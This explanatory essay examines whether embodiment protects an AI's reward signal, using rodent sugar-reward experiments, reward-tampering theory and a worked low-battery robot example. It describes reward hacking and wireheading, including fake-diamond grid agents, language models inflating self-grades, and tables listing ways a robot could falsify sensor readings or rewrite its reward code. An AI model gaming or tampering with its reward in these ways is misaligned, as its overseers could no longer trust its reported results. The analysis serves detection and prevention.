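# Whether a physical body protects an AI's reward signals from exploitation

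## Reward signals, bodies and the two opposing views

A reward signal is a quantity that measures how well a learning system is doing and so changes its later behaviour. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that uses these signals, a program (the "agent") acts, receives a number, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever led to a high one. The rule that produces the number is the reward function. It may be only a few lines of code, but it largely determines what the agent ends up doing. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes gives the example of a board-game program that becomes an expert at winning if it is trained with +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and an expert at losing if the signs are swapped.

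An agent exploits its reward signal when it obtains reward without achieving what the reward is meant to track. A reward function can respond only to the information it receives. Byrnes notes that designers would like to penalise an agent for lying, but in practice they penalise it for getting caught, because the penalty applies only once someone detects the lie. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) gives the hypothetical example of an office-cleaning robot that earns reward for seeing no mess and closes its eyes instead of cleaning.

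Many of the rewards animals learn from start in the body, such as food when hungry, warmth when cold and relief from pain. One view is that these rewards are hard to fake, so an AI built like a brain ought to have a body. The opposing view is that a body does not prevent exploitation, because humans have bodies and still take drugs, watch pornography and play video games. On this view, the risk depends on how hard an agent searches for easy rewards and which ones it can reach.

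### Innate rewards and brain-like AI

In *Two subsystems*, a post in his series on brain-like AI (last revised in January 2026), Byrnes divides the brain according to whether a region learns from scratch. More than 90% of the brain by volume does. This Learning Subsystem, which includes the cortex, hippocampus, amygdala and cerebellum, starts by producing useless output and improves with experience. The rest, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is the Steering Subsystem, which runs on rules set by the genome. One rule is roughly that when the body is short of nourishment, the Steering Subsystem produces a sensation of hunger, starts rewarding the cortex for getting food, and cuts back on growth and fertility. On this account, squirrels learn to bury nuts and humans learn to seek status largely because their Steering Subsystems reward different things.

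Rewards that come from such rules are innate because the rules are in place before learning begins. Wanting to get out of debt, by contrast, is a goal that develops from innate rewards and a lot of experience.

The Steering Subsystem can be fooled because it has its own simple senses and no direct access to a person's common-sense knowledge. Mice flee from an expanding dark shape in their upper field of view because it is often a bird, and a piece of cardboard would presumably trigger the same response. Similarly, a person's innate circuits can respond to a photograph even when the person knows it is only a photograph.

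All this is a hypothesis. Adam Marblestone, a neuroscientist sympathetic to it, wrote in the magazine Asterisk that it is "far from validated in its details". He does point to a 2023 survey of the mouse brain that found a disproportionate share of its cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, where the scheme would put most of the inborn complexity. Byrnes grants that neuroscientists dispute whether the brain does reinforcement learning, and thinks much of the dispute is over how broadly to define the term. The argument about bodies requires only that some rewards precede learning and that a fairly simple mechanism delivers them.

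A brain-like AI is a hypothetical AI that learns within its lifetime as the brain does, steered by innate rewards. The definition does not require hunger. Byrnes thinks such a system would need something like curiosity to get started, but he puts hunger and pain among the drives that developers would have to work out and add on purpose. He expects the default to be rewards that animals don't have, such as one for raising a company's bank balance. Giving the AI a body with needs is therefore a design decision that has to be justified.

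Part of that case comes from neuroscience. In *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, a roadmap of ways brain research might make AI safer, Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024) propose inferring the brain's loss and reward functions and giving selected ones to AI systems. (Training tries to lower the score from a loss function and raise the score from a reward function.) They hope this will, among other benefits, help defend against reward hacking, the field's usual name for exploitation. They acknowledge that scores measuring how closely artificial networks match recordings from the visual brain have hardly moved for six years, and that quite different loss functions can fit the data about equally well.

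Loss functions appeal to Mineault and colleagues partly because they do not depend on what a system is made of. But many of the brain's rewards, as their roadmap describes them, need a body to trigger them. Food reward, for example, has one component that senses calories and fat inside the body and another that comes from the mouth. If the body is what makes such a reward hard to fake, software that copied the function without the body would not have that protection.

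### Gaming and tampering

Exploitation comes in two forms. Gaming leaves the reward machinery intact but feeds it misleading events. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) describes a robotic gripper that learned to place itself between a camera and an object so that it appeared to be grasping the object, while the camera worked as intended. Tampering, also called wireheading, alters the machinery: the sensors, the stored needs, the calculation or its output. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) cites the classic case, experiments from 1954 in which rats with electrodes in their brains' pleasure centres pressed a button that delivered current and neglected food and sleep.

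Papers differ in how they use "gaming" and "tampering". Everitt and colleagues treat virtual reality as tampering with the inputs to the reward function, but add that this is itself a kind of gaming. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) also classifies interference with observations as tampering. In this report, virtual reality counts as gaming because the headset does not alter the eyes or the reward circuits.

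By that test, the sceptic's three examples fall into two kinds. A drug acts on the chemistry of the reward circuits, so it is tampering. Pornography sends ordinary light to a working retina, and video games supply signs of progress and victory through ordinary sight and hearing, so both are gaming in the technical sense.

The distinction matters because the remedies differ. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* recommends better specifying what earns reward to prevent gaming, and designing the agent so that it does not control its reward signal, and cannot come to control it, to prevent wireheading. Bodies also need different protections against each. A second sense in the gut may catch a sweetener that fooled the tongue, but it is no help against an electrode placed further along the path, while a thick skull keeps electrodes out but does not stop photographs from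 fooling the eyes. Evidence from drug addiction therefore bears on how well a body resists tampering, but we can learn rather little from it about whether the body's senses are easy to fool.

### What having a body amounts to

Embodiment means that an agent's sensors, controls and reward machinery are part of the world it acts in, and that the agent has needs, uses up resources and can be damaged. This definition combines at least six properties, and a machine may have some without the others.

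- Needs return. Many innate rewards are homeostatic: they pay for bringing an internal need closer to its set point. Suppose the set point for stored energy is 10 and the current level is 6. A meal worth 3 cuts the shortfall from 4 to 1 and earns a reward of 3. A second identical meal overshoots to 12, which is 2 away from the set point instead of 1, and earns −1. Piling up meals is pointless until the level falls again. Real drives are less tidy. As Mineault and colleagues point out, water stops being rewarding once thirst is gone, whereas the reward for food never quite saturates, since bodies can store fat.

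- Actions cost time and energy, and this holds for faking a reward as well as for earning one.

- Damage is possible. A fall or a poison can impair the senses and limbs that the agent needs for everything it does afterwards.

- Several senses have to agree. The gut's response to calories is a bodily check on the tongue's response to sweetness. Amodei and colleagues make a similar suggestion for software, that a combination of rewards may be harder to hack than a single one, and warn that some bad behaviours will fool all of them together.

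- There is one slow life and nobody resets it. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* observes that a simulation can always start again from its initial state, while a physical robot may break its own hardware. A simulated agent can fail thousands of times on the way to discovering an exploit. An animal that poisons itself fatally gets no second attempt.

- The reward machinery is hard to reach. Tomasik (2014), in an essay on why organisms mostly do not fake their own rewards, notes that no nerves run from the brain's control centres to the connections that store its beliefs, so nobody can adopt a pleasant belief by sheer willpower.

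None of the six obviously requires living tissue. A system's substrate, or what it is made of, is separate from whether it has needs or can suffer damage. A programmer can write recurring needs into a simulation or disable resets. Amodei and colleagues discuss using ordinary computer security to isolate an agent from its reward signal, with no body involved.

A body may also expose an agent's reward signal to tampering. The reward has to be computed somewhere physical, such as a sensor, a set of transistors or a brainstem, and an agent that can act broadly enough on the physical world could in principle tamper with that place. A robot with hands and tools might reach its own reward circuit more easily than a program confined to a board game.

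### The two views

The nearest named advocates of embodiment are Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues, including the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio, in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025). They start from an agent that meets two conditions. It is part of its environment, so the world can change its sensors, its controls and its way of choosing actions. It also drifts towards states from which it cannot recover, with no outside reset, unless it keeps working against the drift. Such an agent does well to preserve its options, which over long periods requires a good causal model of itself and its surroundings. Since other agents affect which options stay open, looking after them can become worthwhile too. They conclude that embodied agents may generalise better and come to care for others. The argument is theoretical, and the paper outlines a framework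 for examining it.

The argument that bodily rewards are hard to fake has to be reconstructed, and its strongest version is as follows. A homeostatic reward depends on meeting a need, so a fake that leaves the need unmet soon stops producing reward, or another sense contradicts it. Trying out fakes takes time and energy and may do lasting harm, and an agent with one life can try only a few. The fakes that would produce the most reward, those that act on the reward machinery itself, are out of reach. An embodied agent can therefore usually get reward with less effort and risk by meeting the need than by faking it. Animals seem to support this, since they mostly eat and mate rather than spend their lives stimulating their own reward circuits.

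Tomasik's explanation of that last fact only partly supports the embodiment view. He mentions diminishing returns and ignorance of how to fake the signal, but he also gives weight to natural selection. If a drug is common enough in a species' surroundings, the individuals that find it less rewarding leave more descendants. A newly built robot would have a body but would not have gone through this selection.

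The sceptical view is also a reconstruction, drawn from work on exploitation in general and not on bodies. Humans have all six properties and still exploit their own reward signals with drugs, pornography and games; Tomasik adds junk food and artificial sweetener. Amodei and colleagues expect the chance of a workable hack to rise steeply with an agent's complexity and the number of strategies open to it. Everitt and colleagues expect tampering to become more common as agents grow more capable, and they look for a remedy in how an agent plans. On this view, a body makes reward signals harder to fake, but an agent with enough search power (the number and quality of strategies it can try or plan) and enough access to the reward path will find an easier way to fake them.

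Stated like this, the two views conflict less than they seem to. Adding a body could reduce exploitation when search power and access stay the same, and exploitation could still rise with search power and access when the body stays the same. The views contradict each other only if someone claims that a body protects against any amount of search, or that it never makes a difference. The dispute is mostly about how large each effect is, which will differ from one system to another.

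A judge therefore has to work case by case. The first step is to trace the path from the event in the world to the change in behaviour, because every later question refers to points on that path. The judge can then compare, at each point, how hard it is to fake the reward with how hard it is to earn it. The human record shows how this comparison has turned out in creatures with real bodies, but humans also have great search ability and a chemical industry, so the judge needs to separate the effects of these from the effects of having a body before applying any lesson to a machine. The next step is to examine the agent itself. Byrnes argues in *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* that an agent which plans ahead is generally trying to do something other than maximise its reward signal, and such an agent might ignore a reward that is easy to fake. But *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026)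 describes agents that used an exploit even though solving the task would have earned more reward, which is a good reason to test a design before choosing between no body, a simulated one and a robot.

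## Tracing the path from bodily event to reward

The path from an event in the world to a change in behaviour is easiest to trace backwards. We can start with the number that changes the learner, find what sets it, and repeat until we reach the condition that the reward should track, such as the energy stored in a body. We can then go back along the chain and mark each point where something could raise the reward without improving that condition.

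Everitt and colleagues offer a rule for deciding which points matter. They draw a diagram whose nodes are an agent's decisions, the states of the world and the rewards, with an arrow wherever one can directly affect another. Influencing a quantity can help the agent get reward only if that quantity lies on a route of arrows from one of its decisions to a reward. The judge can rule out any point that isn't on such a route. The agent won't necessarily influence the points that remain, because an arrow means only that an influence is possible.

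### Altering the reward function or its input

Everitt and colleagues divide tampering according to where it enters the path. Slightly simplified, their model has two steps:

- Oₜ = O(Sₜ; Θᴼ)
- Rₜ = R(Oₜ; Θᴿ)

S is the state of the world at time t, O is the observation that reaches the reward function, and R is the reward. Θᴼ represents whatever determines how the state appears in the observation, such as the condition of a camera lens. Θᴿ represents the settings of the reward function.

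A designer wants the agent to raise R by improving S. Reward function tampering raises R by changing Θᴿ, or by corrupting the feedback that trains the reward function. Input tampering raises R by pushing Θᴼ outside the range the designer intended. (A robot that turns its head changes what its camera picks up, but that is within the range.)

Everitt and colleagues illustrate both with a small grid on which an agent should push diamonds, and not rocks, into a goal area. In one version, two squares hold the rewards for a diamond and for a rock, and stepping on a square flips its value between −1 and +1. The agent earns the most reward by setting both values to +1 and delivering both rocks and diamonds. In the other version, the reward depends on how many diamonds the agent sees in the goal area, and certain squares add a fake diamond to its view, like a picture taped to a camera lens. The agent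 earns the most reward by covering its whole view with fake diamonds and walking to the goal.

Input tampering in this sense includes some reward gaming, such as using virtual reality or holding a picture in front of the camera. When tracing the path to reward, this overlap matters less than where the false information enters, because the entry point determines what could still contradict it.

The classification also depends on which part of the world counts as the reward function. In an AI system, engineers can usually point to a file of code. Nobody has labelled the parts of an animal this way, so whoever classifies the case has to choose a boundary and apply it consistently.

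### The path for sugar

Sugar is a good example because scientists have intervened at nearly every point between the mouth and the learned preference. The condition of interest is the body's supply of energy. Berthoud, Morrison and colleagues (2021), in *Learning of food preferences*, review the evidence, which gives roughly this path:

1. Sweet receptors on the tongue respond to sugar and send a signal to the brain.
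2. The stomach fills and stretches. The nerve endings that respond to stretch are blind to whether the load has any food value.
3. Glucose enters the upper small intestine, where a protein called SGLT1 carries it into cells of the gut lining. Some of these cells signal directly to the vagus nerve, which connects the gut with the brainstem.
4. Glucose also passes into the vein that leads to the liver, and from there affects the brain by a separate route.
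5. The brainstem relays the vagal signal, while the hypothalamus keeps track of how well fed the animal is and adjusts the response.
6. Neurons in the midbrain release dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in reward learning.
7. The animal associates the flavour with what followed and chooses it more often.

In most experiments on this path, a scientist introduces the fake signal. The results show what happens once a fake signal enters at a given point, but they are poor evidence of how likely an animal would be to introduce one there by itself.

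### Fakes in the mouth

Artificial sweeteners activate the sweet receptors but supply no sugar. Tan, Sisti and colleagues (2020), in *The Gut-Brain Axis Mediates Sugar Preference*, gave nine mice a choice between glucose and the sweetener acesulfame K, at strengths that mice find equally attractive. The mice first drank from both bottles at similar rates, but their preference shifted within 24 hours, and by 48 hours they drank almost only glucose. Mice engineered to lack a working sense of sweet taste made the same switch, so the mice must have distinguished the two liquids through something beyond the tongue.

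Sham feeding removes that later information. The animal tastes and swallows, but the food drains out through a tube before the body can absorb it. Ordinarily, a rat stops eating within ten minutes, grooms and goes to sleep (Gibbs, Young and Smith, 1973, *Cholecystokinin elicits satiety in rats with open gastric fistulas*). A hungry rat with an open tube in its stomach keeps eating for hours, according to Berthoud and colleagues. Small amounts of food placed in its small intestine will stop it, as will an injection of cholecystokinin, a gut hormone.

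Gibbs, Maddison and Rolls (1981), in *Satiety Role of the Small Intestine Examined in Sham-Feeding Rhesus Monkeys*, located the signal more precisely by diverting food from the stomach, the small intestine or both. The monkeys ate normal-sized meals only if food accumulated in the small intestine.

These studies depend on the drain working. *Effect of Diet on Preference and Intake of Sucrose* reports 60-minute tests of rats prone or resistant to obesity, using sucrose at 0.03, 0.3 and 1.0 moles per litre. The researchers presented the solutions in random order every other day, tested each at least twice and recorded intake every five minutes. They also verified that every tube was draining, because the rats could have learned something about the solution from sugar that leaked into the intestine.

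Sham feeding is evidence against one part of the case for embodiment, the claim that a fake soon stops producing reward if it leaves a need unmet. Eating is not a direct measure of reward, but a sham-fed rat keeps eating while its need for nourishment remains unmet. Normally, food reaching the intestine triggers a signal, separate from nourishment, that ends the meal, but the surgery keeps food from getting there.

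### Fakes in the gut

The opposite experiment delivers nutrients directly to the stomach, bypassing the mouth. Researchers let a rat or mouse drink one flavour while a tube delivers a glucose-based carbohydrate to its stomach, and another flavour while the tube delivers water. Berthoud and colleagues report that when the animals are later offered both flavours, they take 70–90% of their intake from the one paired with the carbohydrate. In mice, licking for the paired flavour can increase within ten minutes of the first infusion. The method can even turn an inborn dislike of bitter or sour tastes into a preference.

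Sugar can be rewarding without any flavour. Mice will lick an empty spout if licking triggers an infusion of sugar into the stomach. Patrono, Matsumoto and colleagues (2017) trained rats to lick for glucose in much the same way in *Rewarding Effects of Operant Dry-Licking Behavior on Neuronal Firing*.

Infused glucose is still real food. MDG is closer to a fake, because it is a relative of glucose that SGLT1 transports but the body cannot burn. Tan and colleagues found that mice came to prefer MDG strongly over acesulfame K, as they had preferred glucose. They developed no such preference for fructose, which does contain usable energy. This part of the path therefore responds to certain sugar molecules rather than to energy, so an animal can obtain the reward without meeting its need.

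A further check occurs after absorption. *Sugar Metabolism Regulates Flavor Preferences and Portal Glucose Sensing* reports that mice much preferred flavours paired with stomach infusions of glucose to those paired with infusions of MDG. Glucose infused into the vein leading to the liver also raised dopamine in the brain's reward circuits, while MDG did not. So MDG produces a stronger preference than a sweetener, and glucose a stronger one than MDG, as one would expect if each later point added its own test. Berthoud and colleagues mention another possible reason for the difference, which is that MDG builds up in the body and may have effects that work against learning.

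### Fakes in the nerves and brain

Researchers can also activate the nerve directly, without sugar. In *A Neural Circuit for Gut-Induced Reward*, Han, Tellez and colleagues (2018) used light to switch on vagal neurons that serve the gut, and reproduced the main effects of stimulating the brain's reward neurons. Activating neurons on the right, but not the left, kept the animals stimulating themselves, taught them to prefer particular flavours and places, and released dopamine.

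Tan and colleagues intervened one step further along the path, in the brainstem. They offered mice two artificially sweetened drinks, cherry and grape, one much sweeter than the other. In eight of the mice, they had given certain brainstem neurons, most of which respond to sugar, a receptor that let the drug clozapine activate them. They put clozapine in the less sweet drink. After 48 hours, these mice's average preference for that drink had risen from 18% to 61%, although it was still the less sweet one and contained no sugar. In eight mice without the receptor, the preference went from 19% to 21%, so the drug alone did not explain the change.

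An experimenter can also change the brain's hunger signal without changing the body's energy supply. AgRP neurons in the hypothalamus are active when an animal is hungry, and glucose in the intestine reduces their activity. Berthoud and colleagues cite work in which reducing this activity artificially was enough to make animals prefer a flavour.

Beyond this point lie the dopamine neurons, which electrodes and drugs can act on with no bodily event at all.

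### What a bodily check can catch

A bodily check can catch a fake signal only if the fake enters the path before the check, so a fake that enters after the last check goes undetected. The gut can distinguish a sweetener from sugar, and processes after absorption seem to distinguish MDG from glucose. But when light activates the vagus nerve, the sensors in the gut cannot cancel the signal.

Koopmans (1978), in *Regulation of Food Intake During Long-Term Loss of Food from the Intestines*, found something similar for losses. Rats usually compensate within a day if an experimenter dilutes their food before they eat it or before it enters the stomach. But when rats lost a substantial part of their food from the intestines, they did not eat more for five days. Signals from earlier in the path, including the mouth, seemed to keep determining how much they ate.

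A check can also come early enough and still give little protection. In the sugar experiments, the gut signal looks more like a bonus for sugar than a penalty for sweetener. When Tan and colleagues silenced the sugar-responsive brainstem neurons in six mice, the mice still chose sweetener over water but now drank as much sweetener as sugar. A bonus leads mice to prefer sugar when both are available, but the taste of sweetener may still be rewarding when there is no sugar. A check that could block the taste signal would give stronger protection.

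It is unclear how far this applies to people. Tan and colleagues observe that four decades of artificial sweeteners have done little to reduce sugar consumption, and suggest that the missing gut signal may be the reason. *Do Nonnutritive Sweeteners Alter Appetite and Food Preferences in Children?* warns that the rodent findings do not show that the same mechanisms determine children's food choices.

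The role of the vagus nerve is also not fully settled. Tan and colleagues abolished the brainstem's response to gut sugar by cutting the vagus in the neck, and prevented the preference from forming by silencing vagal sensory neurons. In several older studies, however, animals still learned to prefer flavours paired with glucose after the vagus was cut below the diaphragm. Berthoud and colleagues suspect that these cuts were too crude. They may have spared some fibres, allowed others to grow back, or removed so many that the body adapted. Alternatively, the signal may be able to travel by other routes.

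The stages are not independent. Onimus, Arrivet and colleagues (2026), in *The gut-brain vagal axis governs mesolimbic dopamine dynamics and reward events*, cut the same nerve below the diaphragm in 14 mice and gave 14 others a sham operation. Both groups did equally well when each lever press earned tasty food, but the mice with cut nerves pressed less when a reward took five presses. In a separate test, cutting the nerve abolished the mice's preference for a place where they had received cocaine. Signals from the gut therefore seem to affect how strongly the later stages respond, even to a drug that bypasses the gut's sensors. This dependence weakens a tampered reward but does not reveal that it is false.

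### The same path in a robot with a low battery

In a robot whose "hunger" is a low battery, the path from bodily event to reward has five points: the charge in the cells, a voltage sensor that estimates the charge, the reading stored in memory, the code that calculates the reward, and the learner that receives it.

Suppose the set point is 100% and the code pays one unit of reward for each percentage point by which the shortfall shrinks. The cells are at 40%, so the shortfall is 60. If the robot goes to its dock and charges to 90%, the shortfall drops to 10 and the code pays 50. The robot, or someone else with access, could also get reward in these ways while the cells stay at 40%:

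| Point | Possible fakes |
|---|---|
| Charge in the cells | None. Raising the real charge is what the reward is for. |
| Voltage sensor | Stop the motors, so that the voltage recovers from the load and the estimate rises (gaming). Connect a fresh cell to the sensor's wires, or change its calibration (tampering). |
| Stored reading | Write 90 into memory. Block later updates, so that the reading never falls. |
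| Reward code | Lower the set point from 100 to 40, which wipes out the shortfall. Replace the calculation with a large constant. |
| Learner | Overwrite the reward on its way in. Change the learner's settings so that a small reward has the effect of a large one. |

In Everitt and colleagues' terms, faking data at the sensor or in the stored reading is input tampering, and altering the reward code is reward function tampering. Overwriting the code's output also counts as reward function tampering, because the false number appears after the code calculates the reward.

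The fakes also differ in how much reward they can produce. Stopping the motors gains little, because the code already deducted reward when starting them lowered the voltage. The gain and the loss cancel over a full cycle, unless a programmer has set the code to ignore losses. A single false reading of 100% yields 60 units, then nothing more until the reading drops. Replacing the code with a constant, or overwriting its output, has no such limit.

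The robot's equivalent of the gut is a meter that measures the current flowing in from the charger. If the software stores a higher reading only when enough current has flowed, neither the recovering voltage nor the fresh cell on the sensor's wires can raise the stored reading. This check doesn't stop a program from writing 90 straight into memory. To catch that, the software would have to repeat the comparison after the reading is stored, using a record that the robot cannot change.

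One deterrent remains even without a meter. Everitt and colleagues point out that an agent has less reason to corrupt an observation if it needs that observation to act well. A robot that uses the stored reading to decide when to return to its dock will strand itself if it falsifies that reading. Engineers remove this deterrent if they give the robot's navigation a separate, accurate battery gauge. Running out of power is a kind of final check, but the robot learns from it only if someone restarts it and the learner receives some record of the failure.

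### The stored value and the code

The usual mistake in tracing a path is to check only the sensor. A voltage sensor is easy to find and to test against a good meter, but the reward can still be wrong when the two agree. The sensor may correctly read 40% while the memory holds 90%, or the memory may correctly hold 40% while the code calculates reward from a set point that someone has changed. The same mistake in an animal would be to test the tongue and gut and ignore the hypothalamus.

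The mistake shows up in the data when reward rises but an independent measure of the need does not improve. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* gives an example from software without a body. The experimenters trained two small language models on three tasks and had the models grade their own answers. In one condition, the grade was the reward. When Llama-3.1-8B wrote summaries in this condition, reward climbed to about 0.95, while an outside measure of quality stayed near 0.05. In a control condition, where the outside measure supplied the reward, both were about 0.20.

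In a third condition, the models graded themselves but the grade did not affect the reward. Their grades on summaries still exceeded their real scores by about 0.55, so a gap between a reading and the truth can come from miscalibration alone. Evidence of exploitation is a gap that widens when the reading controls the reward, as it did in the first condition, where it reached about 0.92.

Real performance doesn't have to collapse when a model inflates its grades. The other model, Mistral-7B, also inflated its grades but kept an accuracy of 0.75 on arithmetic, so a judge who looked only for failure at the task would have missed the inflation.

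For the robot, a suitable independent measure is the energy delivered by the charging dock, as recorded by a wall meter that the robot can neither reach nor reprogram. If reward rises over a week but the meter shows no increase in charging, the judge can find where the signal was faked by comparing each stage with the next: the true charge with the sensor's estimate, the estimate with the stored reading, the reward from a clean copy of the code with the reward from the robot's copy, and the reward from the robot's copy with the reward the learner received. The signal was faked at the first pair that disagrees. For instance, if the sensor gives 40 but the memory holds 90, the reading changed after it left the sensor, so replacing the sensor will not help.

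## Comparing the cost of faking a reward with the cost of earning it

Saying that a bodily reward is costly to fake leaves out half of the comparison, because a costly fake can still be a bargain if honest work costs more. Faking pays when

reward from faking − cost of faking − cost of discovery > reward from earning − cost of earning

The cost of faking or earning a reward includes effort, time and expected damage. Faking also has a cost of discovery, which covers the failed attempts before a fake works. An agent that expects to reuse the fake can spread this cost over many uses. All costs are measured in units of reward, and they count only if they affect what the agent learns or plans. Wear on a robot's gears may be expensive for the owner, but it doesn't deter a robot whose reward ignores wear.

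A body therefore protects a reward signal only if it makes faking the reward less worthwhile relative to earning it. Making both harder by the same amount gives no protection, unless neither is then worth the effort and the agent stops working altogether. Hardship can even encourage faking. If food becomes scarcer, earning the reward for eating takes more effort, while a drug that produces a similar reward is as easy to get as before.

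### What signalling theory adds

Biologists have had a similar argument about signals between animals. In 1975, Amotz Zahavi proposed the handicap principle, which says that these signals are mostly reliable because they burden the animal that sends them. For example, only a healthy peacock can bear the burden of his tail, so a peahen can trust it as a sign of health.

Számadó, Zachar and colleagues (2023), in *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*, argue that this explanation picks out the wrong cost. They model a signaller that asks for an amount z of some resource, and a receiver that would do best to give the amount ẑ. The signaller's fitness is the benefit B(z) plus a trade-off T(z), which represents everything the signal costs or brings in apart from the resource itself. Honesty is stable if T has this form near ẑ:

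T(z) = D − B′(ẑ)(z − ẑ) − (½B″(ẑ) + ε)(z − ẑ)² + …

Adding B(z) cancels most of the terms and leaves a fitness of about B(ẑ) + D − ε(z − ẑ)². As long as ε is positive, the signaller does best to ask for exactly ẑ. D is what an honest signaller loses or gains, and it can be a large loss, zero or a gain without changing which request is best.

For example, suppose z units of food are worth 10z − z² to a chick. If begging had no cost, the chick would do best to ask for 5 units, but its parent does best to give 3. Now suppose begging costs the chick 4 for each unit it requests above 3 and saves it 4 for each unit below. Asking for 4 units instead of 3 raises the benefit from 21 to 24, a gain of 3 that is less than the added cost of 4. Asking for 2 lowers the benefit to 16, a loss of 5 that is more than the saving of 4. The chick therefore does best to ask for 3, where begging costs it nothing.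 Adding a flat cost of 10 to every request would leave the chick worse off, but 3 would still be its best request.

Many biologists took a 1990 model by Alan Grafen as proof of the handicap principle. Számadó and colleagues point out that the model depends instead on a stronger signal costing a low-quality male more than a high-quality one. In that model, selection favours honest signals despite their cost.

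These results are about models, and the paper offers predictions for biologists to test, but we need only the logic here. The energy that an animal spends on honest foraging is like D, and doesn't show how well its reward signal resists fakes. Drinking sugar water takes a mouse almost no energy, yet the gut's response still steers the mouse away from sweetener because it favours sugar.

### How far the analogy goes

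The analogy between a peahen choosing a mate and an AI's reward function holds insofar as both depend on a proxy that can be faked. The peahen cannot observe a male's health directly, just as the reward function has no direct access to the body's energy supply. In both cases, faking the proxy is tempting when it takes less effort than producing the real thing.

The analogy with animal signalling is weaker on how the receiver changes. Peahens that are easy to fool leave fewer descendants, so receivers may become more discriminating over generations. Számadó and colleagues therefore have to solve for the best strategies of signaller and receiver together. But a robot's reward code normally stays as the programmer wrote it, however long the robot searches for ways around it.

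Another difference is that an agent with write access to its own reward code can set its reward directly, whereas a peacock can't directly set a peahen's opinion of him. Signalling theory is therefore mainly useful for understanding gaming. It is of little use for understanding tampering, where the difficulty depends on barriers to access such as locks, skulls and file permissions.

The need for honest signals is also less obvious inside a single body, whose parts live or die together. Kolodny, Moyal and Edelman (2021), in *A possible evolutionary function of phenomenal conscious experience of pain*, quote Zahavi's answer that reliability matters even when interests are identical, because signals can be mistaken as well as dishonest. They add that plans of action do compete within a brain.

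The difference that matters most for embodiment is how costs are measured. Signalling models measure them in survival and offspring, which no animal can fake. An agent learns about many of its costs through further signals, such as fatigue, pain or a penalty for damage. It may be able to fake those signals too, and then faking a reward would register as a low cost while doing just as much harm.

### Pricing the battery example

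We can now assign numbers to the example of the robot with a low battery, which gets a reward of 50 for docking and 60 for connecting a fresh cell to the sensor's wires. Suppose staff bring its cells back to 40% every night and the code ignores losses. The other numbers are invented for illustration.

| | Dock and charge | Fake with an exposed sensor | Fake with a sealed sensor and a current meter |
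|---|---|---|---|
| Reward per day | 50 | 60 | 60 |
| Effort and time per day | 10 | 5 | 25 |
| Expected damage per day | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Net reward per day | 40 | 55 | 15 |
| One-off cost of discovery | 0 | 200 | 1,000 |

With an exposed sensor, faking the reward yields 15 units a day more than docking, and by the 14th day the robot has recovered what it spent discovering the trick. The need to discover the trick only delays the exploitation, and it disappears if the robot can copy another robot. With a sealed sensor and a meter that has to register incoming current, the robot must both break the seal and falsify the meter's reading. Faking then yields 25 units a day less than docking, so repeating it never makes it worthwhile.

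By contrast, a change that makes every route harder by the same amount doesn't reduce the fake's lead. If weaker motors add 10 units of effort to each route, docking earns 30 and the exposed fake earns 45, a difference of 15 as before.

An imperfect second check can be enough. If the sensor is still exposed but the meter cancels the reward in a fraction p of attempts, faking earns 60(1 − p) − 5, which is less than the 40 from docking once p exceeds 25%. But if the dock breaks, the only alternative to faking is doing nothing, which earns 0, so the meter has to cancel about 92% of attempts. A check that works well when honest reward is available may therefore fail when it isn't. Tan and colleagues' mice fit this pattern, since they preferred sugar to sweetener but still chose sweetener over water.

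The judge also has to find the lowest-cost fake on the whole path, not just the one the designer had in mind. If a program can write 90 into the stored reading at a cost of 1, it earns 49 units a day, more than it would earn by docking, however well the engineers have sealed the sensor.

### Harm that arrives late

Damage is one of the main ways in which a body might make faking expensive, but a lot of damage comes long after the act that caused it. Reinforcement learning usually gives less weight to later rewards by multiplying them by a discount factor for each step of delay. With a factor of 0.99, a harm of 100 that arrives 500 steps later weighs

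100 × 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.66

now. That hardly affects the exposed fake's lead of 15 over docking. To cancel the lead, the harm would have to be about 2,300.

The result is very sensitive to the discount factor. At 0.999, the same harm weighs about 61, more than enough to make docking the better choice. The result also depends on how long a step lasts. If the robot makes one decision per second, 500 steps take a little over eight minutes, but at one decision per day they take more than 16 months. So a body that can be damaged might protect the reward signal of a far-sighted agent and do almost nothing for a short-sighted one with the same hardware.

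Even an agent that doesn't discount the future has to work out which action caused the harm. By the time a joint fails, the agent may have taken hundreds of other actions, most of which had nothing to do with the failure.

### Death corrects a lineage

The most extreme delayed harm is death, and the animal that pays this price learns nothing from it.

Gwern's *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* describes this as optimization on two levels. The inner level learns quickly within a lifetime from signals such as pleasure or a score, which may be misleading. The outer level is slow and wasteful, but it responds to results that nobody can fake, such as death, bankruptcy or the number of surviving offspring. Gwern illustrates the slowness with a business whose only feedback is whether it has gone bankrupt. It gets one bit of information about billions of decisions and cannot tell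 which of them was to blame. Across many businesses, though, good decisions will tend to be more common among the survivors.

The outer level can work without a physical body. Gwern describes a 2018 DeepMind system that played a capture-the-flag game based on Quake. During matches, the agents learned from points for events such as capturing flags, which an agent could accumulate even while its team lost. After each set of matches, a second process compared 30 agents by match results and replaced weak ones with altered copies of better ones. The copies inherited the scheme that turned game events into internal rewards, so schemes that led agents to lose tended to disappear.

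This requires a population, faithful copying, variation and selection. Animals have all four, so in Tomasik's account selection could make a common drug less rewarding to them. *The value of consciousness* similarly argues that things feel good or bad to an animal because seeking or avoiding them was an advantage on average over generations. If a single robot destroys itself while exploiting its reward signal, its loss doesn't improve later robots unless engineers work out what happened and change the next design.

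### Pain as a cost paid at once

Pain is the strongest objection to the view that bodies offer no special protection. It addresses the problem of delay, because a burn hurts immediately even if the infection and the lost finger come weeks later. Gwern compares hunger and thirst to a pop-up message that we can usually dismiss after some thought, whereas pain keeps interrupting. People can push through pain for a good enough reason, as they do at the gym or when getting a vaccination, but it still hurts. Gwern argues that we can't turn pain off because human planning is too unreliable to be trusted with that ability.

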